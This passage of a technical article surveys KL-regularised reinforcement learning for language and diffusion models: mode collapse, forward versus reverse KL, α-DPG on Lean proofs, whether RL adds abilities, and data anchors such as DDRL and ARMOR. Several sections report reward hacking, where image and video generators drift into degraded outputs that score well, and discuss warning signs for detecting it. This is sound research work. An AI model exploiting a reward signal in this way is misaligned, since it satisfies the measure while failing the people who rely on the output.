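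The mathematics does not favour either target. Women make up 15% of American engineers, so a tool that simulates the present workforce should probably produce about 15%. A publisher illustrating a careers guide for children may want half. Van der Linden and colleagues measured 78% in Gemini 2.5, which suits neither purpose. If that figure came from tuning on single answers, perhaps nobody chose it as a target.

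Anyone who sets a target must also specify which outputs it covers. Khalifa and colleagues' constraint covers all biographies together, and the distribution that meets it while staying closest to the reference model changes the proportion of women but not the mix of biographies within each gender. If most of the women in the original biographies are singers, most of the added women will be singers too. The team therefore ran separate experiments that required both a single profession and an even gender split. For scientists, 28.8% of the resulting biographies were about women and 74.7% were about science, against targets of 50% and 100%. A model that answers millions of different prompts would need a target for each kind of prompt where proportions matter, and its developers would have to identify those kinds in advance.

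## Why do models trained this way still lose variety?

A model that keeps a 9 to 1 ratio between two kinds of story still writes both, but trained models often end up with much less variety than that. In the test by GX-Chen and colleagues, a model that earned the same reward for answering 1 or 2 usually settled on one of them. The reason is easiest to find when the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, as it would be from a program that checks mathematical proofs.

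### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves open

Under this reward, a model's average reward equals the share of its outputs that are correct. A model that always writes the same correct proof therefore gets the same average reward as one that writes every correct proof, in any proportions.

A small KL penalty breaks such ties in favour of the reference model restricted to the tied outputs, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. To sample from it, a program draws outputs from the reference model and discards the wrong ones. If $m_0$ is the share of the reference model's outputs that are correct, then

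$$p_*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{m_0} \text{ if } x \text{ is correct}, \qquad p_*(x) = 0 \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

Correct outputs keep their natural proportions. The filtered model is also closer to the reference model than any other distribution that is always correct. If $q$ produces only correct outputs, then $p_0(x) = m_0\,p_*(x)$ for everything it produces, and substituting this into the KL divergence gives

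$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_*) + \ln\frac{1}{m_0}.$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, so the left side is smallest when $q$ is the filtered model, which is why the penalty favours that model.

As β shrinks, the tilted distribution gradually approaches the filtered model. It multiplies the weight of every correct output by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the weights of incorrect outputs unchanged, and rescales. Its correct outputs have the same relative probabilities as in the filtered model, and their total share, $m$, approaches 1. The forward KL from the filtered model to the tilted distribution is $\ln(1/m)$, so it falls to zero. It is about 0.105 when 90% of outputs are correct and 0.010 when 99% are.

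The reverse KL from the tilted distribution to the filtered model is infinite at every β, because the tilted distribution gives some probability to wrong outputs and the filtered model gives them none. Ordinary language models have the same problem because they give every string some probability, so engineers cannot train one by minimising its reverse KL to the filtered model. With the standard objective, they have to aim at the tilted distribution and choose a small β to get close to the filtered model.

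### From β to a rate of correct outputs

The multiplication by $e^{1/\beta}$ also gives β a practical meaning. It multiplies the odds of a correct output by that factor, so taking logarithms gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \operatorname{logit}(m) - \operatorname{logit}(m_0), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(m) = \ln\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

Raising the rate of correct outputs from 0.3 to 0.9 requires 1/β = 2.20 + 0.85 = 3.04, so β is about 0.33. To reach the same rate, β must be 0.23 if the reference model starts at 0.1, and 0.46 if it starts at 0.5. Dymetman suggests choosing the target rate and calculating β from it, because a fixed β produces different rates of correct outputs with different reference models.

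A fixed β also sets different target accuracies for different questions. At β = 0.33, the best distribution is right 90% of the time on a question that the reference model gets right 30% of the time, but only about 17% of the time on a question that the reference model gets right 1% of the time.

Going from 30% to 99.9% correct takes a β of about 0.13. Lowering β further to 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, barely changes the ideal distribution for that question, but it can make a large difference to a real network.

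### Why a limited network settles on a few answers

Dymetman shows the danger with five possible outputs, of which the first three are correct. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. He compares four candidate models, and the last three columns give the value of the objective (average reward minus β times the KL from the reference model):

| Candidate | Probabilities | Correct | KL | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
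|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Single answer | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |
| Near-natural mix | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided mix | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |

The filtered model is best in every column. If the network cannot represent it, only the other three remain, and the near-natural mix is the best of these at β = 0.1. When β falls below about 0.064, the lopsided mix is better because its five extra points of correctness outweigh its larger KL. Below about 0.019, the single answer is best, even though it is the least likely of the three correct answers under the reference model.

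Real networks may well be in this position. A language model only has to learn one likely token at each step to repeat one correct answer. Reproducing the filtered model is harder, because the language model has to adjust its probabilities at every branching point according to how often each continuation ends in a correct answer. For some simple checkers, no standard next-token model can do this exactly.

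Dymetman tested the argument on strings of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, with a string counting as correct if its first and last tokens match. The reference model got 35% right. The model he trained had access only to the previous token, so it could not use the first token when generating the third. It learned to produce correct strings by repeating one token throughout. At β = 0.2 it gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it gave 97% to 000 alone. The filtered model gives about half of its probability to the six other correct strings.

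A model with the same short memory can stay much closer to the filtered model, but the one with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model is right only 39% of the time. This network therefore could not have both variety and high accuracy.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that textbooks link reverse KL to collapse because their example models are too simple to represent their targets. The three-token model is also too simple for its target. But Dymetman also tried a model with enough memory to represent the filtered model, and it still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so collapse also depends on the path training takes. He presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, and his experiment had only 27 possible strings.

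A feedback loop during training can also reduce variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* points out that outcomes a model already produces often receive larger updates. Suppose a model has one adjustable score per answer, and gives probability 0.45 to one correct answer, 0.05 to another and 0.50 to a wrong one. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.5. The standard update raises each correct answer's score in proportion to the answer's probability multiplied by the amount its reward exceeds the average. That product is 0.225 for the first correct answer and 0.025 for the second, so the first becomes even more likely relative to the second, though both earn the same reward.

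This drift depends on the update rule. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that if each update multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers stays the same throughout training. The optimum under a KL penalty also preserves this ratio, so the feedback loop can explain how training misses the optimum but not where the optimum lies.

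*Expected Return* divides each outcome's reward by its probability, but this breaks the loop only if the program can estimate that probability. *MIPS* (2026) notes that the original method counts how often an outcome appears in a small group of samples. When there are very many possible outcomes, nearly every outcome in the group appears only once, so the count cannot distinguish common outcomes from rare ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) instead shifts the updates among correct answers to make those answers equally likely, deliberately giving up their natural proportions.

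### Aiming at the filtered model directly

The forward KL from the filtered model to a language model is finite, so training can use it. The filtered model is the only target here, whereas the forward KL penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues analysed measures distance from the reference model and is traded off against a reward.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, used a family of divergences that runs between the two directions:

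$$D_\alpha(p, p_*) = \frac{1 - \sum_x p(x)^{\alpha}\,p_*(x)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

As α approaches 0, this becomes the forward KL from the filtered model to the trained model $p$, which penalises missing correct answers. As α approaches 1, it becomes the reverse KL, which mainly penalises wrong answers.

Their training method, α-DPG, samples answers from the current model and gives each one the score

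$$\left(\frac{p_*(x)}{p(x)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,$$

with an upper limit of 10 to stop a few rare answers from dominating. It subtracts the average score of the other samples for the same problem and then updates the model as in ordinary reinforcement learning. To calculate $p_*$, the program needs the reference model's rate of correct answers, which it estimates from as few as four samples per problem. The score depends on α as follows:

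| Answer | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, a quarter as common as in the filtered model | 3 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Correct, four times as common as in the filtered model | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, all correct answers get nearly the same score, so the method behaves like ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. At α = 0, a correct answer that has become too common scores almost as badly as a wrong one.

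The team tested this on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with seven billion parameters, and used about 10,000 solvable problems, 200 of which they held back for testing. They measured accuracy on a single attempt and coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. (Researchers call these pass@1 and pass@256.)

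| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Ordinary GRPO gained almost 15 points over the starting model on a single attempt but solved 11 fewer of the 200 problems in 256 attempts. On one problem, it produced the same proof in all 16 attempts. Lower values of α mostly reduced accuracy and increased coverage, the number of problems solved in 256 attempts. At α = 0.96, the model kept nearly all of GRPO's accuracy and solved only one problem fewer than the starting model. The best coverage, at α = 0.25, was only four problems above the starting model's. Because these results come from one model and one task, they show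 the trade-off more clearly than the advantage of any particular setting.

Kruszewski and colleagues also counted the lemmas and commands in the proofs. The variety of lemmas, measured as entropy, was 4.14 for the starting model, 3.87 at α = 0.25 and 2.60 for GRPO. Models with more varied proofs generally had higher coverage.

Coverage, however, measures variety only indirectly. A model that produces only one proof of each theorem still has perfect coverage. The tilted distribution raises the rate of correct answers on every problem, so it can't have lower coverage than the reference model. Coverage can fall only if training makes the model worse at some problems. One plausible reason this happens is that the same network handles all of them, so reinforcing approaches that earn reward on most problems can make the network less likely to use the unusual approach that a hard one needs.

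### Does this training add abilities or concentrate existing ones?

Researchers have used coverage to argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that the original models overtake their trained versions when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem.

Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, extended the comparison to tasks that require using tools over many steps. They compared 14 starting models with their released, fully trained versions on three benchmarks. In a simulated online shop, the starting version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 completed over 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the trained version completed 56%. Training raised the share of tasks that the model always completed from 0% to 26%, but also raised the share it never completed from 12.4%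 to 44.0%.

In 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the trained version gained less from extra attempts than the starting model did. A model that is already accurate has less to gain, so this does not show that the trained version solved fewer tasks in all 36. The companies keep parts of their training recipes secret and use other methods alongside reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

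Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, did isolate it, by comparing 20 models trained with reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from. He split each gain in single-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing within the length limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. The third part, after subtracting the same quantity with the two models swapped, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions. Eight attempts is few, but more would give the starting models more chances and would probably shrink the third part further.

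*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence on the other side. The researchers trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too short to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several rules into a single valid step, which its earlier training had never shown it.

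They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a ready-made language model, on simplifying logic circuits. On four levels of problems that were too long to solve gate by gate, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 attempts. Before training, the model rarely solved any, even within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied one kind of shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never demonstrated or required it.

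These results are more compatible with Yang's than they look. The hard problems were hard because the ordinary solution exceeded the length limit, and Yang would count an answer that now fits as a gain in finishing. With a higher limit, the starting models might have solved some of these problems slowly. The combined steps are still new behaviour, but a test that counts only solved problems can't distinguish them from shorter writing.

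Part of the disagreement is about what "existing" means. A language model gives every string some probability, so strictly speaking, reinforcement learning can only reweight strings the model can already produce. If the starting model answers a question correctly once in a million attempts, the ideal distribution at β = 0.06 gives the correct answer a probability of about 95%. How close training gets to that distribution depends on whether it ever samples the correct answer.

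GRPO, for example, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles and found that a model had a 50% chance of learning a rare correct action when the expected number of groups with at least one success was about 35. Reaching that number takes about 4,400 groups of eight if the action succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and about 4.4 million if it succeeds once in a million. The threshold changes with the learning rate and other settings.

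Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned all 10 physical mechanisms on which more than 10% of its initial answers were right, but only 6 of the 32 on which fewer than 0.5% were. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that a trillion-parameter model's coverage over 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. Training can therefore expand coverage first and concentrate the model's answers later.

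Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer because the outcome depends on what the starting model can do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it can carry out every step but never combines them, training may fail because no attempt succeeds. In Qu's experiments with three small models, a modest number of worked examples showing the steps combined was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

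*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the same on mathematics problems with five models of seven or eight billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered coverage over 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. Coverage rose by 9.8 points after three rounds in which a stronger model first wrote solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of what the trained model could solve, and reinforcement learning followed. Because the new solutions came partly from the stronger model, this is evidence that reinforcement learning can build on a few good examples, but not that it would have found them alone.

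## Should training hold the model to a reference model or to the data themselves?

Examples can restrain a model as well as teach it new solutions. If the model keeps training on examples while its samples are rewarded, it doesn't also need to be compared with a frozen copy of itself, the reference model. A reverse KL penalty makes that comparison on the model's own samples, whereas continued likelihood training measures how well the model predicts the data.

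### Where the reference model is unreliable

To rule out bizarre outputs, a reverse KL penalty relies on the reference model giving them almost no probability. But the reference model is a neural network, and its probabilities are reliable only for inputs similar to its training data. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2025) argues that this is why video generators trained with the penalty still learn to produce blurry or unrealistic videos that score well.

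In a diffusion model, the penalty at each denoising step depends on the squared difference between the noise predicted by the model in training and the noise predicted by the reference model. Both predictions are for a half-finished video generated by the model in training. As training raises the reward, these half-finished videos become unlike any in the reference model's training data, and the reference model's predictions become unreliable. The two models may still agree, since one began as a copy of the other, and the penalty is then small even if the video is getting worse. Small differences at each step can also add up to a large change in the finished video. The reward model is also unreliable on these unusual videos, because it learned from human judgements of fairly ordinary ones.

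Ye and colleagues tested this by training a video model with β = 0.1, a much stronger penalty than usual. The KL divergence levelled off about halfway through training, but videos from a later checkpoint were covered in noise-like textures, so a stable KL divergence does not guarantee normal output. But the run does not prove their explanation, because they did not measure how accurate the reference model's predictions were on these videos. A model can also keep changing while its divergence stays at the same level.

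### How DDRL uses data as the anchor

Their alternative is Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning, or DDRL. It replaces the reverse KL penalty with a forward KL from the data to the model. Combining a forward KL with an ordinary reward would lead to a different optimum from the tilted distribution, so Ye and colleagues also transform the reward:

$$J(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\,e^{-(r(x)-V)/\beta} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p), \qquad V = \beta\log\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

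*V* is a kind of average reward over the data. The transformed reward is always negative and gets closer to zero as *r* rises, so it ranks outputs in the same order as *r*. The best distribution follows in three steps:

1. The only part of the KL that depends on the model is $-\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log p(x)$. Differentiate *J* with respect to the probability of one output, with a multiplier μ to make the probabilities add up to one:

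$$-e^{-(r(x)-V)/\beta} + \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p(x)} - \mu = 0$$

2. Solve for the probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{\mu + e^{-(r(x)-V)/\beta}}$$

3. Set μ = 0. This gives $p^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{(r(x)-V)/\beta}$, which already adds up to one because of how *V* is defined.

The result is the tilted distribution, with the data in place of the reference model. It is the only maximum because the objective is strictly concave.

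For a diffusion model, the forward KL equals the ordinary training loss plus a constant, if the loss weights the noise levels correctly. In practice, then, DDRL is reinforcement learning combined with continued training on the data. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program takes a prompt and a matching video from the dataset.
2. The model generates eight videos for the prompt, and the reward model scores them. The program subtracts the average score from each and divides by β times their standard deviation.
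3. The program adds noise to the dataset video and measures how badly the model predicts that noise.
4. It updates the model to reduce this error, while making the denoising steps behind above-average videos more likely and those behind below-average videos less likely.

The program does not need to keep the reference model in memory. According to NVIDIA's project page, the reference model serves only as a source of samples, which real data can replace. If the original data are unavailable, the program can generate a dataset from the reference model in advance.

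Step 2 does not use the exponential transformation from the objective. Ye and colleagues say they left it out to keep reward scales comparable with those of other methods. Training with the transformation might also have been hard, because at β = 0.01, a video that scored 0.1 below *V* would have a transformed reward of −e¹⁰, or about −22,000.

Leaving out the transformation changes the optimum. In the earlier medical example, the tilted distribution at β = 1 gives the vague, incomplete and detailed answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. With the plain reward and a forward KL, the probabilities are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44, so the detailed answer, which invents a dosage, becomes about twice as likely. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the effective β vary by prompt. The theorem therefore does not describe the algorithm that Ye and colleagues ran, and the support for that algorithm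 comes from its experimental results.

### What people thought of the videos

Ye and colleagues tested DDRL on the two-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's generator of physically realistic video. They compared it with FlowGRPO, which has a reverse KL penalty, and DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty but starts all the videos for a prompt from the same noise. They ran each method with two rewards. VideoAlign averages scores for visual quality, motion and how well the video matches the prompt, and VBench averages five measures, including motion smoothness and background consistency.

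In an early test, each method trained the smaller model for 256 rounds, and people then compared the resulting videos with the original model's. DDRL's videos won 32% of the comparisons and lost 16%, with the rest tied. The videos from DanceGRPO and from FlowGRPO at two values of β won only 4–8% and lost 32–84%, even though the rewards had risen.

For the main comparison, the team reduced this damage by stopping every method after 128 rounds. They also used more than 15% of their compute to tune the rival methods. Fifteen researchers made about 9,600 pairwise comparisons of videos without knowing which method had produced each one. The table gives the results for text-to-video generation with the VideoAlign reward. DDRL's lead is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

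| | Reward, 2B model | DDRL's lead, 2B | Reward, 14B model | DDRL's lead, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.408 | 22.9 | 0.359 | 8.4 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | 10.5 | 0.494 | 4.9 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.408 | 6.7 | 0.476 | 6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – | 0.555 | – |

DanceGRPO earned the highest reward on the smaller model, but voters preferred DDRL. The reward's three components may explain the difference. DanceGRPO's videos scored higher for visual quality and motion, but their score for matching the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50. DDRL improved all three scores.

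DDRL also led in the other settings, which used VBench as the reward or generated video from a starting image. Its 24 leads ranged from 3.1 to 22.9 points. If the votes were spread evenly, each lead comes from about 400 comparisons, and with half of them tied, the standard error would be about 3.5 points. The smallest leads could be due to chance, but all 24 are unlikely to be.

A stronger reason for caution is that about half of the voters had co-written the paper. The voting was blind, but people who had worked with these methods for months might recognise the oversaturated colours typical of DanceGRPO. DDRL was also the only method that trained on real videos during reinforcement learning, and these came from the same distribution as the test set. Some of its lead may therefore come from extra training on suitable data, which could also have been combined with a reverse KL penalty.

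The votes also don't support the team's claim that only DDRL raised rewards in a way that people liked. In seven of the eight settings, DDRL beat the original model by a wider margin than it beat DanceGRPO, which suggests that DanceGRPO usually improved the videos too. But voters in this main comparison didn't compare DanceGRPO with the original model directly.

Doubling DDRL's training to 256 rounds raised the VideoAlign reward for videos generated from text from 0.604 to 0.627, and voters liked the results no less. In a separate experiment, the team skipped 20,000 rounds of supervised training and applied DDRL directly to the pretrained model. Rewards were about as high as with that training, and the loss on the data was nearly the same (0.119 against 0.121). NVIDIA has since used DDRL in the released Cosmos2.5 models.

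### The same anchor without real data

A second experiment removed the advantage of real data by anchoring DDRL to images that the original generator had produced. The team trained this generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to render the text requested in a prompt, such as the words on a shop sign. The reward measured how accurately a program could read the text back. The team selected versions of each model with similar accuracy and asked people which images they preferred.

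| | Text accuracy | ImageReward | DDRL's lead in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 1.13 | not compared |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.80 | 53.0 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.845 | 1.03 | 22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 1.14 | – |

ImageReward is a separate model of human preferences that played no part in training. With the two competing methods, the model learned to produce simplified images with large, easy-to-read text in the centre. DDRL kept more of the original style and detail. The images it used as an anchor often contained misspelled text, but the model still learned from them what realistic backgrounds looked like, and the reward corrected the spelling.

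This test is the paper's best evidence for the forward KL itself, because both anchors now come from the same generator. DanceGRPO was run here as FlowGRPO without the KL penalty and with shared starting noise, so the results also suggest that the reverse KL penalty helped, though less than the forward one. But DDRL's text was slightly less accurate, and a model optimized less for the reward will usually look more like the original.

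People cannot check every training run for reward hacking, so Ye and colleagues suggest some warning signs. When a model's loss on the data rose by more than 10%, most of its outputs showed reward hacking. A sudden jump in rewards or a sharp fall in their standard deviation may also be a warning. They have not found a reliable automatic test. The loss on the data is a poor basis for comparing DDRL with other methods, because only DDRL directly minimises it.

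At DDRL's optimum, with or without the transformation, equally rewarded outputs keep the ratio they had in the dataset, so any bias in that ratio remains. Designers can change the ratio by changing the dataset. In the earlier example, a dataset with as many stories about female surgeons as about male ones would make the two equally likely, while using samples from the reference model as the dataset would preserve that model's 9 to 1 ratio.

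### Later tests

In *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared DDRL with other methods on Z-Image, an image generator. They ran each method with four rewards and measured image quality separately. The table compares an ordinary KL penalty, DDRL and their own method, Conditional Contrast Regularization (CCR). It reports quality as DeQA, a score from a model that rates images.

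| Reward used in training | Reward: KL | DDRL | CCR | Quality: KL | DDRL | CCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (requested objects) | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.960 | 3.24 | 3.64 | 4.33 |
| PickScore (preference) | 0.842 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 3.71 | 3.77 | 4.35 |
| HPSv2.1 (preference) | 0.377 | 0.330 | 0.367 | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.46 |
| Three rewards combined | 1.456 | 1.384 | 1.431 | 3.87 | 3.74 | 4.36 |

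DDRL earned less reward than the ordinary KL penalty in all four settings. Across seven measures of quality in each setting, it did better 17 times, worse nine times and equally well twice. Most of the improvements were with GenEval and PickScore, and Zheng and colleagues call the gains uneven. In every setting, though, DDRL earned more reward than *GARDO* (2025), which applies the KL penalty only to selected samples.

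The comparison does not test DDRL as Ye and colleagues used it on video, because Zheng and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and anchored the model to images from another generator, Qwen-Image-2, rather than to photographs or Z-Image's own output. No people voted on the results. The tests show that a data anchor does not reliably improve quality, but they provide little evidence about how well real data would have worked.

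*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a data anchor made of real videos. It aimed to produce more realistic motion in generators that turn a still image into a video. Ordinary training on about 4,000 real clips instead made individual frames look better but reduced a score for the amount of motion from 4.39 to 2.69, so many videos were almost static. Real clips contain plenty of motion, but the training loss did not specifically reward preserving it.

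The team then combined the same training with a reward for motion that resembles real video. With one reward and no other safeguards, the model hacked the reward even though every update also included real data. Its motion improved on a standard benchmark, but its appearance score fell from 83.68 to 81.62, and a measure of its distance from real videos rose from 396 to 503.

The team traced part of the problem to the noise levels. High levels mostly determine layout and motion, while low ones determine fine detail. The program had set the levels for the two kinds of training independently, so the real data often failed to restrain the model at the level where the reward was changing it. When both used the same level, the distance from real videos fell to 472. The full method, which added a second reward and kept updating the reward models, reduced it further, to 402, and restored the appearance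 score to 83.63. Its motion score was 4.35, close to the original 4.39.

### Improving the reference anchor

CCR, the most successful method in the Z-Image tests, still relies on the reference model. It exploits a technique called classifier-free guidance, which image generators commonly use. At each denoising step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

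$$\text{guided prediction} = \gamma\,v_{\text{prompt}} + (1-\gamma)\,v_{\text{no prompt}}$$

At γ = 1 there is no guidance. Larger values produce clearer images that match the prompt better. Without guidance, the original Z-Image scored 0.258 on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects. With γ = 5 it scored 0.667.

CCR nudges the model in the direction of the difference between the reference model's two predictions. It scored best on nearly every measure of quality, including sharpness, which guidance is known to improve. The test is therefore somewhat favourable to CCR, but CCR also improved how well the images matched their prompts.

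Many recent methods turn guidance off during training to save time. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, point out that this ties the model to the unguided reference model, which produces poor images. They instead penalise the difference between the guided predictions of the trained model and the reference model. In terms of the ideal distributions, this is equivalent to keeping the model tied to the unguided reference and adding a reward for images that guidance makes more likely.

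Because a penalty on predictions limits changes to the entire path from noise to image, it can also penalise a model for taking a different path to the same distribution of images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that compares the finished images.

In one version, the program generates a group of images for a prompt and adjusts each image's reward. The adjustment rises with the image's average distance from the others in the group and falls with its average distance from images made by the original model. If the group has become too uniform, an unusual image gets a higher reward, as long as the original model might have produced something like it. Because the adjustment depends on what the model currently generates, it can discourage a loss of variety that a fixed score for individual images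 would miss.

Passaro and colleagues also kept the usual penalty because it stabilises training. At the same reward, their method increased diversity on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by up to 29% and reduced drift from the original model by up to 12%, compared with methods that used only the usual penalty. These results suggest that some failures of anchoring to a reference model come from how training measures distance from it, and that replacing the reference model with data is not the only remedy.

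### Anchoring language models with text and answers

Language-model developers used data as an anchor before DDRL. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), was a version of GPT-3 trained with a learned reward and a reverse KL penalty. Reinforcement learning made it worse at some standard language tasks, such as reading comprehension and translation. The team therefore mixed in continued likelihood training on text from GPT-3's pretraining:

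$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}[\log p(x)]$$

Here γ sets the weight of the pretraining text. Mixing in this text reduced the performance losses on these tasks and worked better than raising β. The reference model $p_0$ had already learned from demonstrations of good answers, so the KL penalty kept the model close to that style of answering. The pretraining text preserved broader abilities that the reinforcement learning prompts seldom exercised.

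*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses correct answers as the anchor instead. Huang and colleagues studied language models that learn mathematics from a verifiable reward, and found that accuracy on new problems eventually fell while the training reward kept rising. The checker was still accurate, but the model had become too specialised in approaches that worked on the training problems. Lambert, by contrast, considers such rewards robust to over-optimisation.

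To see whether a KL penalty could prevent this, they took Qwen2.5-Math-7B at its best point, froze a copy as the reference model and continued training. Penalties with β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while β = 1 stopped it but also prevented further improvement. Raising β reduced the reverse KL sharply, but the forward KL from the reference model fell much less. The model was still losing solutions that the reference model could produce, and the reverse KL hardly penalises this. Ye and colleagues' explanation involves strange outputs on which the reference model is unreliable, but here the penalty fails even if every output is ordinary.

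For each problem, ARMOR collects a group of answers from the current model and adds one correct answer from the reference model. It generates the reference model's answers during training and discards wrong ones, because including them pushed the current model away from the reference model and made training less stable. Huang and colleagues suggest storing good answers for reuse to reduce computation, but they have not tested this.

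The other part changes the update to account for where the answers came from. Instead of comparing the new and old models' probabilities directly, the program compares two mixtures:

$$\frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_0}{\alpha\,p_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_0}$$

The usual algorithm stops an update once the ratio of new to old probability moves too far from one. Mixing in $p_0$ makes this ratio change more slowly, especially for tokens to which the reference model assigns high probability. The program can therefore make larger updates to those tokens, whether it is reinforcing a correct answer or correcting a mistake that the reference model often makes.

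The table compares the best version of the model from ordinary training with that same version after further training with ARMOR. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions. The average also includes AIME 2024, which the team used to select the versions it reported, so the two separate columns are a less biased test.

| | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average of three tests | Average, solved within 16 attempts |
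|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary training | 15.2% | 69.4% | 40.6% | 60.5% |
| With ARMOR | 18.1% | 76.1% | 45.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, ordinary training | 28.1% | 71.7% | 45.6% | 70.6% |
| With ARMOR | 34.5% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 72.2% |

Accuracy rose and the share of problems solved within 16 attempts did not fall, so the model did not simply concentrate on fewer solutions. Each part of ARMOR contributed. Performance on new problems rose and then collapsed when training used only the changed update, while training with only the anchor answers was stable but reached a lower peak. Periodically replacing the reference model with a newer version also helped.

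The gains were smaller with another training algorithm, QAE. The average in mathematics rose from 43.1% to 44.8%, but accuracy on general science questions fell from 40.8% to 39.0%. QAE ignores most of the answers in each batch, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the anchor answers were often among those ignored.

### When are real data the better anchor?

Real data have the clearest advantage when the reference model has learned them badly. Gao, Zha and Zhou (2025), in *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning*, dispense with the reference model but still apply a penalty to the model's own samples. They use the score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy example should change to become more probable. (Despite its name, it has nothing to do with the reward.) Diffusion models normally learn an approximation of it, but it can also be estimated from the data:

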